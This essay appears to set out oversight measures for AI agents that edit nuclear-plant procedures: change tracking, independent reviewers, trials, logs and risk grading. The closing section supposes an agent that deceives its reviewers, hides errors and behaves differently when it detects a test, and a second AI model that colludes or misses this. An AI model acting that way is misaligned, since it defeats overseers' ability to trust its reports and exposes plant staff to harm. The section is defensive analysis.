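The program has to tie each number to a step and an equipment label, or an edit could move the ten-minute hold to a different valve without raising an alarm. It should also treat 600 seconds as equal to 10 minutes, since reviewers who see many false alarms will start dismissing them. To catch silent drift, it has to look for vague words such as "about" as well as numbers. But it can't check whether the hold was necessary.

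The reviewer needs a link from the step to its technical basis. Suppose the hold has an identifier that leads to the engineers' note about the wrecked seals. The software shows this note to the agent before it drafts and to the reviewer afterwards, and blocks the deletion until an engineer has addressed the note. This check is the most likely to keep the hold in the procedure, but only if the plant recorded the reason correctly. Many steps will have no recorded reason, and an agent could treat that as permission to delete them, so the software should send such steps to someone who knows the equipment.

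### What S1000D records

These checks are easier to automate if the software can distinguish steps from cautions. S1000D, an international specification for technical manuals, makes this possible by dividing a manual into labelled "data modules", which are small, self-contained units stored in a shared database. According to S1000D's *Getting Started*, each module has one section for its content and another for its identification and status.

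*S1000D Issue 4.0.1 Tagging and Authoring Guidelines* (Junod, Moore and Deuell, 2014) explains how the US Naval Sea Systems Command uses the S1000D format. Each release of a module gets a new issue number. Writers must mark every change except editorial ones and give a reason, and the publishing software collects the reasons into a revision summary. Changed and deleted modules stay in the database. The specification had reached Issue 6.0 by 2024, so details may have changed.

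The pump edit could satisfy all of these rules. "Shortened for readability" is an acceptable reason for an update, but it doesn't explain why the hold was there. If the writer believed the agent's note and treated the change as editorial, the rules wouldn't require the writer to mark it or give a reason. Junod and colleagues include deletions among the changes to mark, but the only types of change they list are "add" and "modify", so it isn't obvious how a writer should label a deleted step.

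The change marks can also be incomplete. Marking individual words is optional, and the author can publish a manual without any change marks or leave a reason out of the summary. When there are too many marks, the project removes them and starts again from a new baseline. PTC, which makes S1000D software, has separate lists for "changed" modules, which show their marks, and "revised" modules, which don't. Each new revision summary replaces the previous one.

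Leaving out old change marks is reasonable for technicians, who would struggle to read a page full of them, but a reviewer looking for gradual, unnoticed changes has to go back to the old modules in the database.

S1000D would still be a good foundation. In the Navy's examples, procedural steps have their own identifiers, and a plant could attach each step's technical basis to its identifier. The plant would have to add its own rule against deleting a step without consulting its basis.

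### Two reviewers

Independent review is hard to achieve, because the second checker often knows what the first expects to find. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) studied mandatory double checks on medicines. According to a summary by the consultancy Human Reliability (2024), staff complied with the policy more than 90% of the time but made truly independent checks in only 1% of cases.

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether their errors are independent of the first reviewer's. Assume 1,000 edits contain 10 dangerous errors and each reviewer, working alone, catches 70% of them. The first reviewer misses three. If the second errs independently, they miss 30% of those three, which leaves 10 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.9, or about one error, but if they simply follow the first reviewer, all three remain.

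Most pairs of reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, give the standard equations for how far one human failure raises the chance of another. If *k* is the second person's usual chance of failing and *d* is the degree of dependence, the chance of failing after the first person has failed is *d* + (1 − *d*)*k*. With *k* = 0.3, the results are:

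| Dependence | *d* | Chance that the second reviewer also misses an error | Errors left out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30% | 0.9 |
| Low | 1/20 | 33.5% | 1.0 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 40% | 1.2 |
| High | 1/2 | 65% | 1.95 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 3.0 |

These values of *d* are conventions from a 1983 handbook that, as Yang and Park point out, gave no documented basis for them. The equations describe successive actions by plant operators, not document reviews. Yang and Park's own estimates, from students on a reactor simulator, ranged from about 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions. Those figures are probably too high, because every pair listed had at least one double failure and each estimate comes from only 12 to 16 trials.

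The 70% figure is also an assumption. If reviewers missed two-thirds of errors, as the doctors who checked AI-drafted messages did, between four and seven of the ten would remain.

A second reviewer can make things worse. Watson and Sides (2018) report in *Check Mate* that organisations trust two-person checks despite little evidence that they work, and that one person sometimes does better alone. At a British nuclear operator, such checks had become a superficial routine, and some staff relied on the other person to spot errors.

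An AI model used as the second reviewer may not be independent, even if it comes from another company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes. Two human reviewers who put their questions to the same assistant could have the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes how people who consult the same few models can pick up the same errors, which then no longer cancel out.

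Starting two reviews from different documents is an easy way to make them more independent. One reviewer reads the draft and looks for faults. The other uses the technical basis to list what the procedure must contain before opening the draft. The second reviewer's list would include a ten-minute hold, so the reviewer would look for it and see that it is missing from the draft.

### On the equipment

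Next, a technician tries the new steps on the pump. S1000D can record this trial, since PTC's *Verification Page* has options for a check at a desk, on the product, or both. The trial has to end with a functional test, because the shorter version is easy to follow and completing it doesn't show that the pump works.

The test also has to be run after someone has drained the pump and its suction pipe. Otherwise there may be no air in the high bend, and the pump will run normally. Running the test after draining could wreck the seals, so a person has to watch the flow and be ready to stop the motor. One run may not be enough. If trapped air reached the casing after only one job in five (an invented figure), a single trial would have an 80% chance of passing.

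The plant can then release the new version for one of its three pumps and keep the old version for the others, so that a bad edit cannot disable all three. S1000D supports this with applicability tags, which restrict a step to particular equipment. In an example from Junod and colleagues, a step about an automatic chain lubricator applies only to the bicycle that has one. But a standby pump may not run for months, so the plant will learn nothing from a limited release unless it schedules some runs. A limited release also leaves two versions in use, and a technician could take the wrong one to the job.

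Early feedback from operators may be misleading. Those who remember the hold may keep waiting ten minutes out of habit, which would make the new version look safe until somebody new does the job. The plant should ask operators whether they did anything that the page doesn't call for, rather than whether there were any problems.

If someone discovers the fault, the plant has to withdraw the edit. Restoring the text is easy because S1000D keeps even "deleted" modules and allows writers to reinstate them. Staff also have to collect printouts, correct the training handout, and check whether anybody copied the edit into other procedures. Finally, they have to find every pump that operators returned to service under the shorter version, since those pumps may contain air. They can do this only if work records show which revision each operator used.

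### What a clean record proves

After a long run of good edits, somebody will probably suggest dropping some of the checks. Suppose 1% of edits contain a dangerous error and errors occur independently. The chance of finding none in *n* edits is 0.99^*n*, which is 5.004% for 298 edits and 4.954% for 299. A plant therefore needs 299 checked edits without a dangerous error before it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. If it finds one, it needs 473 checked edits in total.

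This assumes that the checks catch every error. If they catch only 70%, a true error rate of 1% looks like 0.7%, and the plant needs 427 edits with no detected error. The edits also have to resemble those the plant wants to trust the agent to make. A record of correcting form numbers is poor evidence that the agent can edit pump procedures. The count should start again when the supplier changes the model.

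At a 1% rate of dangerous errors, a nuclear plant that makes 250 procedure changes a month, the middle of the IAEA's range, would still have two or three dangerous errors every month. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 edits with no dangerous errors, or about a year's work at that pace.

Spot checks can help estimate the error rate, but they are a poor way to stop individual errors. If a plant checks a random 100 of the 1,000 edits, it has about a 35% chance of picking none of the ten bad ones.

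### Records for an investigator

If the pump fails anyway, an investigator will want to know how the hold disappeared. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) defines a log broadly, to include the model's instructions, responses, reasoning and use of tools, as well as what the tools returned and when. For the pump edit, the plant should keep:

- the supervisor's request and any standing instructions to the agent;
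- the name and version of the model;
- every search, including those that found nothing;
- every file the agent opened, with its revision number and the passages the agent received;
- every draft, with the agent's reasoning and actions between drafts;
- the results of the automatic comparison, and who overrode any alarm;
- the reviewers' comments and approvals.

With these records, the investigator could tell whether the agent never opened the note about the seals, opened an outdated copy, or had the right note and deleted the hold anyway. The edited page would look the same in each case, but the remedies differ. If the agent never had access to the note, it needs access, while an outdated copy is a fault in document control. If the agent had the right note, the investigator would have to examine its instructions and the model itself.

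*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) considers the agent's written reasoning especially important because it often shows what the agent intends to do before it acts. An investigator should still give more weight to the record of which files the agent opened, since the reasoning may leave out what influenced the edit.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends storing complete records by default, while weighing this against storage costs and privacy. Pump procedures contain little personal information, so privacy matters less here than how long to keep the log. The five-year minimum for records of procedure changes at US nuclear plants is too short. The log should be kept for at least as long as the procedure stays in use.

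### Whether the checks cancel the time saved

If every edit went through all these checks, AI could easily take more time than it saved. Software can apply the marked passage, the comparison and the basis link to every edit with little effort, but the checks that take people's time should depend on how much harm the step could cause. The hours in this table are invented.

| Harm if the step is wrong | Example | Checks by people | Hours per edit |
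|---|---|---|---|
| Low: staff would notice at once, with no damage | Correcting a form number | One reviewer | 2 |
| Medium: staff would notice soon and could repair the damage | Reordering the steps for cleaning a filter | Two independent reviewers | 6 |
| High: injury, loss of safety equipment, or a fault that could stay hidden | Removing the pump hold | Two independent reviewers, a trial, limited release and follow-up | 16 |

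By the IAEA's figures, 250 changes a month take about 2,750 hours to research, draft, review and approve. If an agent cut research and drafting to one hour of a person's time per change, giving every edit the full 16 hours of checks would bring the total to 250 × 17 = 4,250 hours. With 10% of edits in the high group, 30% in the medium group and 60% in the low group, the total would be 1,400 hours, about half the original figure. With half in the high group and only a fifth in the low group, it would be 2,800 hours, so the agent would save no time.

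Engineers who know the equipment should grade the steps by risk in advance, because the length of an edit and the agent's description of it are poor guides to its risk. *Aerospace series*, a standard for notices of change, also treats minor changes separately, but it relies on the designer to identify them. American Airlines classified its new way of removing DC-10 engines as minor. A step with no recorded reason should start in the high-risk group until someone finds out what it is for. At a plant with few basis documents, this could mean that grading saves no review work until staff record the missing reasons.

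Another objection is that existing change control is already enough. Its stages largely are, since a well-run plant already verifies, validates, reviews and approves its changes. A separate approval route for AI edits would probably add more paperwork than safety.

However, the existing process relies on a writer who researches the technical basis before drafting, and the time this takes limits how many drafts reach the reviewers. An agent can skip the research and still produce any number of tidy drafts. The plant therefore needs the automatic comparison, the basis links and the log, as well as a cap on the number of AI edits so that reviewers have enough time for each one.

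### If an agent misleads its reviewers

These checks assume that the agent makes honest mistakes. If it misled its reviewers, a detection rate measured on ordinary errors would not apply to errors it had hidden where reviewers seldom look. A run of 299 clean edits would also mean little if the agent behaved differently whenever it detected a test. Reviewers could no longer rely on its change notes, written reasoning or choice of sources, and a second AI model might miss the deception or go along with it.

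Checks that don't depend on the agent's account would be more reliable. Software could still block changes outside the marked passage and compare the draft with the approved text. A reviewer could still read the engineers' own note about the seals, and a test would show whether the pump moves water. These checks would work only if the agent could not alter the comparison software, the basis documents, the test results or its own log.
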